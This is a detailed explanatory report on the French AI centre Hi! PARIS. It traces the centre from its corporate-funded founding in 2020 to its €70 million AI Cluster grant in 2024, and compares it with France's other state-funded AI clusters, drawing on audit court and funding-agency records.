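# Hi! PARIS in France's national AI strategy and among the French AI Clusters

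## The first AI institutes, and how Hi! PARIS grew up outside them (2018–2022)

Hi! PARIS is a French research and teaching centre for artificial intelligence and data science. Institut Polytechnique de Paris (IP Paris), a group of engineering schools that includes École polytechnique, founded it with the business school HEC Paris. They announced it on 15 September 2020, according to *Hi! Paris*, a page on the French AI news site ActuIA. In 2024 the state made it one of nine "AI Clusters", university-led centres that share €360 million, as the education news agency AEF info reported. Hi! PARIS received €70 million of that. Until then it was outside the network of institutes on which France had built its public policy for AI research.

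President Emmanuel Macron launched the national AI strategy on 29 March 2018, and its first phase ran to 2022. The Agence nationale de la recherche (ANR), the national research funding agency, ran the competitions for research money. The Cour des comptes, France's audit court, reviewed the results in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). By its count, the state planned to spend €1.5 billion in the first phase and committed a little under €1.3 billion, of which €588 million (46%) went to AI research. These amounts are approximate because, the court complained, the administrations in charge had great difficulty reconstructing their own figures.

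### From the Villani report to the call of July 2018

The idea for the institutes came from Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament whom the government had asked in September 2017 to study what France should do about AI. In his March 2018 report, he recommended creating interdisciplinary AI institutes, or 3IA institutes, across the country. According to Vie publique's *Le développement de l’intelligence artificielle, risque ou opportunité*, he wanted to help French public research compete with the "almost unlimited" means of the large private companies.

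Four months after the proposal, the state offered €100 million by 2022 for four or five institutes in ANR's *Appel à manifestations d’intérêt pour la constitution d’Instituts interdisciplinaires d’intelligence artificielle* (2018), dated 25 July. The money would come partly from a state investment programme and partly from the research ministry. Bidders had a little over nine weeks to apply, until 11 a.m. on 28 September.

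ANR's *Instituts interdisciplinaires d’intelligence artificielle* (2018) set conditions that were hard for a loose alliance to meet. A public university, school or research body had to coordinate each bid. The state would pay at most a third of an institute's budget. The institute's public partners had to contribute at least another third, in cash, equipment or staff time, and companies the rest. By the full application, a bidder needed firm corporate commitments for 20% of the budget and a realistic path to 33% within three years. ANR expected an institute to involve 100 to 200 people, run on €10–20 million a year, at least double the number of students it trained, and bring its teams together on one campus by a stated date.

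Research chairs were the core of each institute. A chair is a multi-year grant to a leading scientist for doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and equipment. The holder would spend half or all of their working time on the institute's work.

ANR split the selection into two steps. Sites first submitted a file of at most ten pages, which an international jury graded and ranked. A steering committee under the research minister then made proposals, from which the prime minister chose a shortlist. In the second step, shortlisted sites wrote a full scientific project and proposed their first chairs. The call also announced separate support for AI chairs elsewhere in France, and state money later reached researchers at Hi! PARIS through those chairs.

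### Four winners

Aude Billard, a professor at the Swiss technical university EPFL, chaired the jury. The thirteen members listed in ANR's *Jury* worked for employers in eight countries, and none worked for a French institution. They included Michael Jordan and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Google, and Joëlle Pineau of McGill and Facebook.

On 6 November 2018 the government shortlisted Paris, Toulouse, Grenoble and Nice on the basis of ten-page files. ANR's *Liste des projets proposés pour la seconde phase* records an A+ for the Paris and Toulouse projects and an A for the other two. The government gave all four the 3IA label on 24 April 2019, so no site was eliminated in the second step.

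| Institute | Coordinating institution | Grade in 2018 | Chairs | Favoured applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIRIE (Paris) | Inria, the national computer science institute | A+ | 48 | Health, transport, environment |
| ANITI (Toulouse) | Université fédérale Toulouse Midi-Pyrénées | A+ | 24 | Transport, environment, health |
| MIAI (Grenoble) | Université Grenoble Alpes | A | 31 | Health, environment, energy |
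| 3IA Côte d'Azur (Nice) | Université Côte d'Azur | A | 47 | Health, regional development |

The chair numbers come from the Cour des comptes and do not match the order of the grades. Toulouse, graded A+, has half as many chairs as Nice, graded A.

In the French government's *Lancement de 4 Instituts Interdisciplinaires d’Intelligence Artificielle (3IA)* (2019), ministers promised the four institutes a combined total of at least €75 million from the investment programme over four years, and at least €225 million including contributions from public and private partners. The national research organisation CNRS, a partner in all four, reported the same total. An equal split would have given each institute just under €19 million from the state over the four years, or about €14 million a year including the partners' money, which is within the range ANR had set. The actual shares may have differed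 considerably, and the jury was to review the institutes after two years and could then adjust the grants.

According to Inria estimates cited by the court, over four years the network of institutes brought together more than 500 researchers and over 150 partners, most of them companies, paid for nearly 500 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, and trained more than 13,000 people a year. Inria was assessing a programme it helped to run, since it coordinated the national research programme and led PRAIRIE. Other results in the court's report are more modest. Only 8% of the 150 chairs were international. ANR had asked each institute to set an ambitious target for new companies, but the four together proposed only six start-ups, and three were created.

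They also started slowly. The state signed its agreements with them only in the summer of 2020, and the court dates their effective start to 2021. In *Bulletin No 113* (2021) of AfIA, the French association for artificial intelligence, an issue largely about the institutes and chairs, ANITI's directors give September 2019 as its official start. The 2019 date probably refers to the formal opening and the court's date to the arrival of working teams.

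### Why Paris-Saclay lost, and who stood with it

Université Paris-Saclay, south of Paris, was the most surprising absence from the shortlist. Its candidate was DATAIA, an institute for data science and AI that already held a state grant under another programme. DATAIA also had links to the origin of the scheme. Its offices were in Palaiseau, in the département where Villani held his seat, and its experts included Marc Schoenauer, the Inria researcher who had assisted him with the report.

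Research Professional News reported on 6 November 2018 that the government had not chosen DATAIA, and gave no reason. ANR's rules provided for a published jury report naming the weaknesses of each failed bid, but no explanation for DATAIA's failure has surfaced. A bid from Lille, humAIn, also failed. In Université de Lille's *Les Hauts-de-France restent mobilisés autour de l’intelligence artificielle* (2018), humAIn's partners attributed the result to an extremely competitive process and said they would continue together as a federation. Geography may have counted against Paris-Saclay, though this is a guess based on the rules and no document supports it. Villani had wanted institutes all over the country, there were at most five places, and PRAIRIE, which was rated A+, already held one for the Paris region.

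Seven years later, the audit court argued that the selection had depended more on the intrinsic features of the submitted projects than on the structural strength of the institutions, whereas a private investment fund would have looked at the institution first. This "may have led" (*a pu conduire*) to the exclusion of major universities such as Paris-Saclay. The court added that this approach had committed the state to research directions that risked becoming outdated before the institutes were properly running.

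The criticism has some force. DATAIA's directors counted more than 1,000 researchers in 42 laboratories by 2021, which a fund that backs institutions would have found hard to ignore. But the criticism applies better to the second step of the competition than to the first, where Paris-Saclay was eliminated. According to ANR, the first step was meant to find sites with enough potential, and its criteria included the number of top researchers, their publications and the commitments of partners. If the jury did underrate institutions, it did so in a round meant to assess them, using ten-page files. Guillaume Boudy, then head of the government's investment secretariat, had defended the outcome when the state awarded the labels, saying that the programme was concentrating its money on the sites the jury had found most advanced, most visible and best prepared.

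The later founders of Hi! PARIS were already involved in Institut DATAIA. The institute's *Les experts de l’intelligence artificielle* (2018), a press note of 5 April 2018, lists HEC among DATAIA's fourteen founding members, along with École polytechnique, the statistics school ENSAE, and Institut Mines-Télécom with its schools Télécom ParisTech and Télécom SudParis. École polytechnique, ENSAE and the two Télécom schools are now part of IP Paris. The note also presents an HEC law professor, David Restrepo-Amariles, as one of DATAIA's experts. It shows that HEC and these schools belonged to the institute five months before the deadline, but not that they signed the 3IA bid. Only the letters of commitment in the file could show whether they did.

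On 1 January 2021, DATAIA became the AI institute of Université Paris-Saclay alone. The twelve partners it lists in the AfIA bulletin no longer include HEC, École polytechnique, ENSAE, Télécom ParisTech or Télécom SudParis, which had by then set up their own centre, Hi! PARIS.

### A centre on company money

HEC and the engineering schools already shared a doctoral school and joint master's degrees when they announced Hi! PARIS in September 2020. Inria had joined by July 2021, when Gaël Richard, Thierry Foucault and Éric Moulines described the centre to readers of AfIA. They wrote that corporate donors paid for it "entirely" and that the five founding donors were L'Oréal, Capgemini, Total, Kering and Rexel. They did not say how much the donors gave, so the centre's early budget cannot be compared with that of a 3IA institute.

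They were specific about what the money was for:

- chairs to recruit professors from the international market, with a target of 30 appointments by 2025;
- fellowships, that is, yearly research budgets for people already at HEC, IP Paris or Inria's centre there;
- projects of one to three years that joined at least two of the partners;
- doctoral grants, with a target of 150 new doctoral students;
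- a team of engineers and a "data factory" to help researchers with experiments and software.

Students from both institutions also took part in hackathons using problems and data from the donor companies. The education technology start-up HFactory, which ActuIA covered in March 2022, developed at the centre.

Like a 3IA institute, Hi! PARIS had chairs, an international committee of ten scientists to award them, a plan to train more students and close ties to industry. Its research ranged from the statistics of deep learning, especially how to estimate a model's uncertainty, to the effects of AI on markets, work and law. Its initial funding came from companies, whereas a 3IA institute had to persuade companies to cover a third of its costs and the state would match part of what they gave. The founders also didn't have to follow ANR's calendar or go through its reviews, but they had no state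 label to show to recruits or partners.

The donors paid only for what Hi! PARIS added to an existing base, much of which was public. That base included some 300 researchers and the facilities of the centre's founding institutions. Under ANR's rules for the 3IA institutes, contributions of this kind counted towards the public partners' third.

### State money through the individual chairs

In April 2019 the government kept its promise to researchers outside the four institutes by announcing two further ANR calls of about €20 million each, one for individual AI chairs and one for doctoral programmes. The first call produced 43 chairs, which began in 2020. France's defence innovation agency co-financed four of them, and universities, companies and local authorities also contributed.

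According to the Cour des comptes, initiatives such as DATAIA, Hi! PARIS and SCAI, the AI centre of the Sorbonne Université alliance, largely absorbed these chairs. The court gives no breakdown. AfIA prints the names of all 43 holders with their projects but without their employers, so the number at Hi! PARIS remains unknown. It was at least two, if the holders stayed where they were: DATAIA's note of 2018 presents both Éric Moulines and Michalis Vazirgiannis as professors at École polytechnique. Moulines connects the whole story. He appeared as a DATAIA expert in 2018, won one of the state's chairs, and in 2021 helped to present Hi! PARIS to the French AI community. (His chair project happens to be called SCAI too, and has nothing to do with the Sorbonne's centre.)

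DATAIA counted 16 winning projects on the Saclay site and held a day-long event for them in September 2020, the month Hi! PARIS was announced. École polytechnique is on the same plateau, so some of the 16 may belong to its professors, and the figure is not a reliable count for either centre. Saclay still did well in the second call after failing in the first. Université Paris-Saclay also won a doctoral programme with at least 60 grants, half of them funded by ANR.

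Hi! PARIS had neither the 3IA label nor its grants, but some of its researchers held state money from the same strategy. ANR gave that money to individual scientists for their own projects, under a call that opened more than a year before the centre existed. Because the money was not a grant to Hi! PARIS, it does not contradict the donors' claim to have paid for the centre.

By 2023 the state had both labelled and unlabelled AI centres, with no clear division of work between them. That April the court asked for a definition of each group's purpose and for multi-year funding to match. The labelled institutes' first grants were due to end that December, and a deputy in the Assemblée nationale asked the government to decide quickly on their future. 3IA Côte d'Azur had already begun to create and renew chairs on the assumption that the money would continue, and its partners could not commit to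 recruitment without a guarantee.

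## How Hi! PARIS won €70 million in the AI Cluster competition (2023–2024)

The state's next competition was open to both labelled and unlabelled centres, so Hi! PARIS could bid for the same label as the four 3IA institutes. President Macron announced it in June 2023 at Vivatech, the annual technology fair in Paris, two months after the audit court had asked for clearer rules. In the French government's *France 2030 : Emmanuel Macron annonce un effort sans précédent de la France* (2023), ministers offered €500 million for five to ten universities and schools that could become European and world leaders in AI. They wanted at least three French institutions firmly in the world's top 50 for AI, and twice as many highly trained specialists.

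### Two ways in

The four 3IA institutes had a first round to themselves, without preselection, according to ANR's official record of the competition, *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt IA Cluster*. All other bidders, including Hi! PARIS, went into a second round and first had about a month to write a letter of intent.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 June 2023 | Publication of the call |
| 17 July 2023 | Deadline for letters of intent: 16 received, 14 admissible |
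| 26 July 2023 | Preselection meeting |
| 9 November 2023 | Deadline for full bids: eight received |
| 8–10 January 2024 | Hearings: three bids recommended, three rejected, two sent back for resizing |
| 5 March 2024 | Start of an extra review, after the budget cut |
| 11 April 2024 | Deadline for revised files |
| 19 and 23 April 2024 | Final favourable recommendations |
| 21 May 2024 | Macron's announcement of the winners |
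| 4 November 2024 | Prime minister's decision |

The preselection committee consisted of officials from the government's investment secretariat, the research and digital ministries and the national AI coordinator's office, joined by the chairs of the scientific committee. They assessed the letters without interviewing the bidders, using three criteria: the consortium and its positioning, training, and funding. Six of the 14 admissible letters did not lead to a full bid. ANR does not say whether the committee rejected all six or some bidders withdrew.

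All four 3IA institutes won, though the scientific committee first told two of them to resize their projects. In the second round, five of the eight full bids won. The 3IA institutes had the easier route, but they had also already been through one competition and had several years of state-funded work to show.

### What the committee judged

The scientific committee had 16 members. Its co-chairs were Stuart Russell, who is known for his warnings about the risks of AI and had served on the 2018 jury, and Antoine Bordes, a vice-president at the defence company Helsing. Nine members worked in France, compared with none in 2018. Several of the nine came from companies, including the defence and electronics group Thales and the AI firms LightOn and Owkin. Conflicts of interest are likely in such a small community. ANR barred members from reading or discussing any bid on which they had a conflict,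 but its record does not list the conflicts it found.

Three committee members reported independently on each bid. The full committee then discussed it and sent the bidder eight questions, four common to all projects and four specific to that bid. At the hearing, the bidder's delegation had 30 minutes to present its answers and the committee had 45 minutes to question it.

The members assessed each project in nine areas:

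- the consortium;
- training;
- research and innovation;
- Europe and international standing;
- dissemination;
- ambition and strategy;
- governance;
- funding;
- environmental impact.

They graded each area A, B or C. An A meant that the project met the criteria satisfactorily, a B that it was convincing on most points but had serious weaknesses requiring substantial changes, and a C that it failed overall. The project as a whole also received a mark on a similar scale.

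The committee had to consider whether courses met employers' needs, whether the research would strengthen industrial partnerships, and how much private money the state's grant would draw in. These criteria probably suited a centre that had relied on corporate donations since 2020, but this is only an inference, because ANR sent the committee's reports to the bidders and published neither the reports nor the marks. The winner's own account, HEC Paris' *The Interdisciplinary Center Hi! PARIS wins the Call for Projects Cluster AI* (2024), attributes the win to excellence in teaching, research, innovation and technology transfer, and to the variety of the training.

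AI safety was not among the criteria, but two of them were related to it. One was a project's contribution to companies' and the public's understanding of AI's scientific and societal issues. The other was its fit with the priorities of the national strategy, which included trustworthy AI. A bidder could therefore earn credit for safety research, but the criteria did not require the committee to mark down a bid that had none. The French government's *France 2030* (2024), the press release that named the winning clusters, also announced a separate programme on one part of AI safety, the evaluation of advanced AI.

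After the January hearings, the committee recommended three second-round bids straight away. It postponed its verdict on two others and asked for resized versions. ANR does not name those two, so Hi! PARIS may have been in either group.

### The budget cut

Before the two resized bids came back, the state cut the budget from €500 million to €360 million, shortened the projects from seven years to five, and asked for an unplanned extra review. These changes applied to everyone. Whichever group Hi! PARIS was in, it had to submit a revised file by 11 April, five weeks after the review began.

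The two resized bids had a second, hour-long hearing before the scientific committee. The committee of officials and scientific chairs decided on the other seven surviving bids, including those of the 3IA institutes, from written documents. Most of the scientists who had recommended those seven projects therefore had no formal say on the shortened versions that the state funded.

The total fell by 28% according to ANR's figures, but the amount per year hardly changed, from €71 million under the old plan to €72 million under the new one. The Cour des comptes reports a 20% cut because it starts from €450 million, which means the yearly amount rose from €64 million to €72 million. Neither body explains why the starting figures differ. The government had publicly offered €500 million, so 28% is the better measure of what bidders lost against the original call.

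The Cour des comptes gives two reasons for the cut. The government had less to spend under France 2030, the investment plan that pays for the clusters. After ChatGPT arrived, it also wanted to move money into generative AI, where France depended almost entirely on foreign technology. In the court's view, the renegotiation disrupted the selection, narrowed the projects and shortened their time horizon.

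The shorter funding period was probably the greater loss, since the yearly amount held up. A doctoral contract in France usually lasts three years, so a five-year grant can cover full contracts only for students who start in the first two years. The court had already criticised the 3IA institutes' four-year funding as too short compared with that of similar centres in Germany. Hi! PARIS had also named its project "Cluster 2030" and set its most prominent target for that year, but five years from the prime minister's decision end in November 2029. The grant contract sets the exact dates.

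It is unknown how the state arrived at €70 million for Hi! PARIS. ANR describes the marks and recommendations in detail but does not explain how individual grants were set. AEF info's *Clusters IA* (2024) reports that Grenoble's MIAI, which also received €70 million, had asked for nearly €100 million. That reduction of about 30% is close to the overall cut. Hi! PARIS may have lost a similar share, but this cannot be checked without its original request.

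### What Hi! PARIS proposed

HEC and IP Paris each announced the victory on 22 May 2024, and each named itself first among the consortium's leaders. ANR lists only IP Paris as coordinating institution. Under ANR's *Règlement relatif aux modalités d'attribution des aides des projets financés* (2023), the agency pays the whole grant to the coordinator, which can pass shares on to its partners. Within a year of the grant agreement, the partners must also sign a contract on who does what, who gets what and who owns the results. Neither school's announcement gives HEC's share of the grant.

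The consortium was wider than the original centre. The CNRS, the Université de technologie de Troyes and the École nationale des ponts et chaussées joined HEC, Inria and the five schools that then made up IP Paris. The École des ponts, an engineering school, has since become IP Paris's sixth school (IP Paris, 2025). Éric Moulines, who had presented the centre to French AI researchers in 2021, led the project.

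IP Paris (2024) lists seven research areas:

- mathematical foundations of AI;
- AI for society;
- generative AI and foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many applications run;
- trusted, frugal and interpretable AI, where "frugal" means sparing with data and energy;
- AI for science and engineering;
- AI in robotics and in cyber-physical systems, which link software to machines;
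- AI for the economy.

The seven areas on the list cover most of the field, from theory to applications. Trusted AI, which is grouped with energy use, is the area closest to safety. The announcement gives no breakdown of how the money would be divided among the seven areas.

The partners said they would "contribute to doubling the number of AI graduates" through new courses in the engineering schools and new master's programmes. They also wanted to lead the world in undergraduate AI education and to offer more training to people already in work. The promise to double graduates repeats the government's aim for specialists almost word for word, and the partners gave no starting number or date. The Cour des comptes reports that the nine clusters together trained 39,200 people in 2023 and have a target of 101,600 in 2030.

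The centre also planned to double its team of research engineers and to develop computing and data facilities with Genci, the national agency for high-performance computing. A programme called Hi! School would look for talent in secondary schools, including among girls, which addressed the call's criterion on diversity in training and research.

The boldest figure is 100 unicorns, start-ups worth more than a billion dollars, by 2030. HEC Paris wrote that the centre would "contribute to the emergence" of them through its existing start-up programmes. News Tank's *IA Cluster* (2024), a report in the specialist education press, dropped that qualification and stated in a heading that Hi! PARIS would create 100 unicorns. Even contributing to 100 is hard to see as a target for one centre, since the Cour des comptes counted 16 unicorns using AI in all of France in 2025. If 100 did appear by 2030,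 it would be hard to tell how many Hi! PARIS had helped.

### What the €70 million can buy

ANR limited the state's contribution to half the project's cost, excluding some overheads, and required companies to contribute at least 20%. A grant of €70 million therefore implies a project of at least €140 million, with at least €28 million from companies. Companies could be partners but could not receive any of the grant.

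Companies could contribute equipment and staff time as well as cash, according to ANR's answers to bidders' questions, *Appel à projets IA Cluster* (2023). The agency suggested valuing each Cifre thesis, a doctorate done while employed by a company, at €200,000, so 140 theses would cover the companies' entire €28 million share. Companies also needed to commit for only three or four years, and bidders could make a reasonable projection for the rest.

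Hi! PARIS appears to have met this condition easily. The Cour des comptes puts its private co-financing at 43% and names Capgemini, TotalEnergies, Schneider Electric, L'Oréal and Vinci. The court does not define the percentage. If it is a share of the total cost, like the 20% minimum, the companies' share is at least €60 million. But the same table lists two other clusters at more than 200%, which cannot be a share of a total, so the figure needs some caution. The court's list omits Kering and Rexel, which HEC still counted among the centre's donors in May 2024.

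The rules on staff are a more serious constraint. ANR excluded the basic pay of public institutions' permanent staff. The grant can pay for doctoral students, engineers and others hired for the project, and for up to €50,000 a year to replace professors who teach less because of it. The Cour des comptes found that the clusters spend the money mainly on temporary contracts with no guarantee of continuation. It concluded that such competitions are badly suited to creating lasting courses because they do not pay for the permanent teachers those courses need. This is a difficulty for Hi! PARIS, which has promised to help double the number of AI graduates. Its schools will have to fund permanent posts from their own budgets, or the new courses may end when the grant does.

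### From the announcement to the first payments

Macron named the winners on 21 May 2024, but the prime minister did not sign the decision until 4 November. That delay of five and a half months was almost exactly as long as the reviewers had taken to assess the full second-round bids and make their final recommendations.

The Cour des comptes blames the long delays partly on how France 2030 works. Any investment above €15 million needs approval from the plan's executive committee and then from the prime minister, which takes several months. The smallest cluster grant was €20 million, so the rule applied to all nine. The court also mentions that decisions tend to wait for political confirmation at annual events such as Vivatech. The dates are consistent with this, since Macron announced the competition at the 2023 fair and its winners on the sidelines of the 2024 one. The court accepts that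 part of the delay came from the state's wish to examine the projects properly.

The court's chronology is less reliable on one point. It puts the first commitments of money two years after the candidates submitted their bids. According to ANR's calendar, the second-round bidders filed their full projects just under a year before the prime minister's decision, and their letters of intent less than 16 months before it. The court correctly puts the first commitments three years after the scheme was first announced in November 2021.

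During the wait, the state gave the 3IA institutes bridging funds to continue their work. Hi! PARIS still had its corporate donors, including Schneider Electric, which had supported the centre since 2022 and later renewed for three more years, as IP Paris' *Schneider Electric renews its sponsorship with Hi! PARIS* (2025) reports.

By 30 June 2025 the state had paid the nine clusters €61.2 million, or 17% of the €360 million. The Cour des comptes does not break the payments down by cluster. A proportional share for Hi! PARIS would be about €12 million, though each grant contract has its own payment schedule. Paying 17% is not slow for a five-year programme less than eight months after the prime minister's decision. By then, however, more than a year had passed since Macron announced at the Élysée that Hi! PARIS had won.

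## Hi! PARIS compared with PRAIRIE, MIAI and the other six clusters

Hi! PARIS received 19% of the €360 million that the state granted to the nine AI Clusters. Only PR[AI]RIE-PSAI, the successor to the PRAIRIE institute, received more, and MIAI in Grenoble received the same amount. Together these three received 60%. The four clusters in the Paris region received 56%. The figures in the table come from the Cour des comptes (November 2025).

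| Cluster | Lead institution | Before 2024 | Speciality | State grant | Private co-financing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR[AI]RIE-PSAI | Université PSL | 3IA institute | Health, society, digital humanities | €75M | 33% |
| MIAI Cluster | Université Grenoble Alpes | 3IA institute | Systems, energy, industry | €70M | 36% |
| Hi! PARIS Cluster 2030 | IP Paris and HEC Paris | Centre outside the 3IA network | Economics, management and business, engineering | €70M | 43% |
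| PostGenAI@Paris | Sorbonne Université | Centre outside the 3IA network | Law, society and ethics, biosciences and health | €35M | 42% |
| ENACT | Universities of Lorraine and Strasbourg | None listed | Human–AI interaction, materials, health | €30M | 48% |
| DATAIA | Université Paris-Saclay | Centre outside the 3IA network | Physics, health (cancer) | €20M | 220% |
| ANITI | Université de Toulouse | 3IA institute | Aeronautics, transport | €20M | 20% |
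| 3IA Côte d'Azur 2030 | Université Côte d'Azur | 3IA institute | Health, observation and environment | €20M | 222% |
| SequoIA | Université de Rennes | None listed | Cybersecurity, environment | €20M | 45% |

The four former 3IA institutes received 51% of the money. The three centres that had developed outside their network received 35%, and more than half of that went to Hi! PARIS. HEC and several IP Paris schools were among DATAIA's founding members in 2018. Hi! PARIS, which they later created, won a grant three and a half times as large as DATAIA's. ANR has not explained the difference.

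### What the co-financing percentages mean

In its answers to bidders, ANR defined the private co-financing rate as all company contributions, including those from companies that are not formal partners, divided by total project cost. The court does not say whether it used this definition, but it cannot have calculated its rates for DATAIA and 3IA Côte d'Azur this way, because both are above 200% and a share of total cost cannot exceed 100%.

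The percentages cannot all be shares of the state grant either. Under ANR's *Règlement relatif aux modalités d'attribution des aides* (2023), a project must cost at least twice its grant. If ANITI's 20% were a share of its grant, companies would cover at most 10% of the total cost, half the minimum ANR required. PR[AI]RIE-PSAI and MIAI would also fall short, with companies covering no more than 17% and 18% of their total costs.

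The figures for PostGenAI@Paris are a further check. When the state named the winners, News Tank reported that the cluster's industrial partners had promised more than €32 million. That is over 90% of its grant, but 42% of a total cost of about €76 million. This total is plausible for a project that had to cost at least €70 million.

Seven of the nine rates are therefore almost certainly shares of total cost. The other two, which are very high, probably compare company money with the state grant, which would mean about €44 million in company money for each of those clusters. On the Côte d'Azur, companies forecast €75 million over seven years, or about €54 million over five, which is roughly in line with that estimate.

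This reading supports the estimate of at least €60 million in company money for Hi! PARIS, compared with at least about €50 million each for PR[AI]RIE-PSAI and MIAI. The amounts could be higher, since any of the three projects may cost more than twice its grant. Hi! PARIS has probably raised the most company money of the three, which is unsurprising because it relied on corporate donations until 2024. But DATAIA and 3IA Côte d'Azur appear to raise more than two euros from companies for each euro from the state, while Hi! PARIS may raise less than one.

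The Cour des comptes counts private co-financing among the clusters' successes, because it is far above the 20% minimum overall and so shows demand from companies. ANITI, however, only just reaches the minimum. The court's figures come from financing plans, so they measure what companies have promised rather than paid.

### PR[AI]RIE-PSAI and MIAI

PR[AI]RIE-PSAI is the closest rival to Hi! PARIS in size and location. Its members are the five institutions that launched PRAIRIE in 2019: Université PSL, Université Paris Cité, the CNRS, Inria and the Institut Pasteur, a biomedical research centre. PSL leads the cluster, though Inria coordinated PRAIRIE. Hi! PARIS was founded by two institutions, neither of them a conventional university, and brought in new members for its bid.

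PR[AI]RIE-PSAI and Hi! PARIS have similar teaching plans, but Hi! PARIS has more to build at the undergraduate level. PR[AI]RIE-PSAI planned a complete path from bachelor's degree to doctorate, as well as continuing education, with a launch set for September 2025. It could build on undergraduate courses that PSL already ran, including a double degree in AI and the science of organisations at Dauphine, PSL's management and economics university. It also planned an international bachelor's degree and a master's in AI and society. Hi! PARIS wants to lead the world in undergraduate AI teaching, but most of its members are engineering schools, whose main degree is at master's level.

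PR[AI]RIE-PSAI aims to extend PRAIRIE's work to every discipline, especially the humanities and the arts. By 2030, it also aims to multiply the number of new AI theses each year. Hi! PARIS's clearest speciality is economics and business. The court lists no other cluster under that heading, although HEC is not the only business school in the clusters. Insead belongs to the Sorbonne's cluster and Skema to the one on the Côte d'Azur.

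Their targets for new companies differ much more. PR[AI]RIE-PSAI aims to help create 50 deep-tech start-ups, companies built on new science or engineering, by 2030. Hi! PARIS's target for the same year is 100 unicorns. France had 16 unicorns that used AI in 2025. The court counted more than 1,000 French AI start-ups that year, twice as many as in 2021. If the number of start-ups kept doubling every four years and the same proportion became unicorns, France would have about 38 such unicorns in 2030. Even if Hi! PARIS had helped all of them, it would be about 62 short of its target.

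The unicorn target is best read as a slogan, even though valuations can rise quickly in a boom and the unicorns Hi! PARIS has in mind need not all be AI companies. The target of fifty start-ups is also ambitious, given that the four 3IA institutes together created three in their first phase, but a cluster can at least count the companies it has helped to found.

MIAI received the same grant as Hi! PARIS and has a narrower theme. Its director, Éric Gaussier, described the theme to AEF info as embedded, interactive and generative AI that is frugal and reliable and serves people and the environment. Embedded AI runs inside a device such as a vehicle or a sensor, often with little power or memory. MIAI also works on links between physical systems and data systems, and on AI and quantum technology. At least three of Hi! PARIS's seven research areas overlap with MIAI's work: generative AI and foundation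 models; trusted, frugal and interpretable AI; and robotics and cyber-physical systems.

The companies that support MIAI fit this theme, including the chipmaker STMicroelectronics, the electricity distributor Enedis and the telecoms manufacturer Huawei. The main companies that support Hi! PARIS come from consulting, energy, cosmetics and construction, and all use AI in a large business. Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment, supports both clusters.

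MIAI has also spread over a wider region. The universities of Clermont Auvergne and Savoie Mont Blanc joined for the new phase, though Gaussier said MIAI remained centred on Grenoble. Lyon's institutions bid separately and lost, so France's third-largest city has no cluster of its own. Gaussier said MIAI would work with the Lyon institutions but could not bring them into the consortium. Hi! PARIS also added members, but all its member schools except the Université de technologie de Troyes are in the Paris region.

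### The other six, and where the work on trust and security is

PostGenAI@Paris grew out of SCAI, the Sorbonne's AI centre, and its grant is half the size of Hi! PARIS's. Its 21 programmes combine research, teaching and innovation, and its partners include the Paris public hospitals, Sciences Po and the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases. ENACT, in eastern France, focuses on language models, AI for engineering and scientific discovery, and digital health. It plans 18 research chairs and aims for 150 doctoral theses in 2030. DATAIA brings together 14 higher education institutions and research organisations, along with others such as the Gustave Roussy cancer institute.

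3IA Côte d'Azur received €19 million for 2019–2023, so its new grant of €20 million barely changes its public funding. Its executive director, Diana Sebbar, said after the announcement that the partners would have to adapt their economic model to the state's decision. The consortium has nevertheless gained two members, the air force's École de l'air et de l'espace and the engineering school Centrale Méditerranée.

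Five of the nine clusters specialise in health, which weakens one argument for the new system. The Cour des comptes writes that more precise themes give each cluster a local character and could make the clusters complementary if they are well steered. That is a fair description of Hi! PARIS in business or SequoIA in cybersecurity, but the five clusters working on health could easily duplicate each other's work.

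Trustworthy and secure AI is most prominent in two of the clusters with the smallest grants. ANITI in Toulouse works on systems whose decisions are explainable, fair, reliable and robust enough for high-risk sectors such as transport. It planned 19 new chairs and eight large programmes, and wanted to extend the methods of DEEL, an earlier programme on AI that could pass formal certification. ANITI's English website lists three of these large programmes so far: PhySimAI, AI4ENV and one on health. SequoIA (short for "Security, Confidence, AI") in Rennes applies AI to cybersecurity, defence, the environment and the ocean. Its members include the Saint-Cyr military academy and the naval school.

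ANITI and SequoIA together have €40 million, 11% of the total. At Hi! PARIS, trusted AI is part of one of seven research areas. If the cluster divided its grant equally among the seven, that area would receive €10 million, half of ANITI's grant. The actual amount is probably smaller, because the grant also pays for teaching and innovation.

Other clusters use similar language more loosely. MIAI includes reliability in its theme, and DATAIA lists ethics among the challenges it wants to address. Science|Business' *France has committed €360 million to nine AI clusters* reports that the Sorbonne's president, Nathalie Drach-Temam, called for "open, ethical and honest" AI at the inauguration of PostGenAI@Paris. Most of the more specific plans concern the reliability of industrial systems or protection against attack. To evaluate and secure AI models themselves, the state created a separate body,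 Inesia, which brings together Inria and three other public organisations. The state had set aside €36 million for this work but had committed none of it by 30 June 2025.

### Links between the clusters

The best-documented link between the clusters is shared membership. Inria and the CNRS both belong to at least five clusters: PR[AI]RIE-PSAI, Hi! PARIS, PostGenAI@Paris, ENACT and 3IA Côte d'Azur. Institut Mines-Télécom has schools in both Hi! PARIS and SequoIA. Researchers in different clusters may therefore work for the same organisation, but that alone does not mean the clusters run a joint programme.

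The four former 3IA institutes have a joint teaching programme called the École française de l'intelligence artificielle. Each runs a state-funded project to develop AI courses, and they intend to put the courses under a common brand. MIAI credits its project with doubling the number of students it trained. Hi! PARIS is not one of the four, so in this respect the division between centres with and without the 3IA label has continued after the label ended.

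ANR also asked reviewers to consider whether each consortium could become a leading node of a national AI network. When bidders asked in September 2023 how to position themselves in the future network of clusters, the agency replied that it could not say, because nobody yet knew who the members would be. The clusters appeared together around the AI Action Summit of February 2025, but it is unclear whether the network now has its own budget or rules.

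Several companies support more than one cluster. Of the backers the court names, Safran supports three clusters, while Thales, Airbus, GE Healthcare, the grid operator RTE and Meta each support two. Schneider Electric is the only main backer of Hi! PARIS that also appears on another cluster's list. The clusters may compete for these companies' budgets, but the lists are equally consistent with companies choosing different partners for different subjects.

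Competition for staff is more likely, especially between the four clusters in the Paris region, which all recruit from the same small pool of candidates. The court instead reports competition between universities and private employers, who pay AI specialists far more.

### Who runs the programme

ANR manages the grants, Inria steers the programme, and two departments of the research ministry also monitor it. Inria already coordinated the research part of the national strategy. A mission letter of April 2024 extended that role to higher education in AI, in the same month as the final recommendations on the bids. The national AI coordinator, who oversees the whole strategy, has essentially one deputy.

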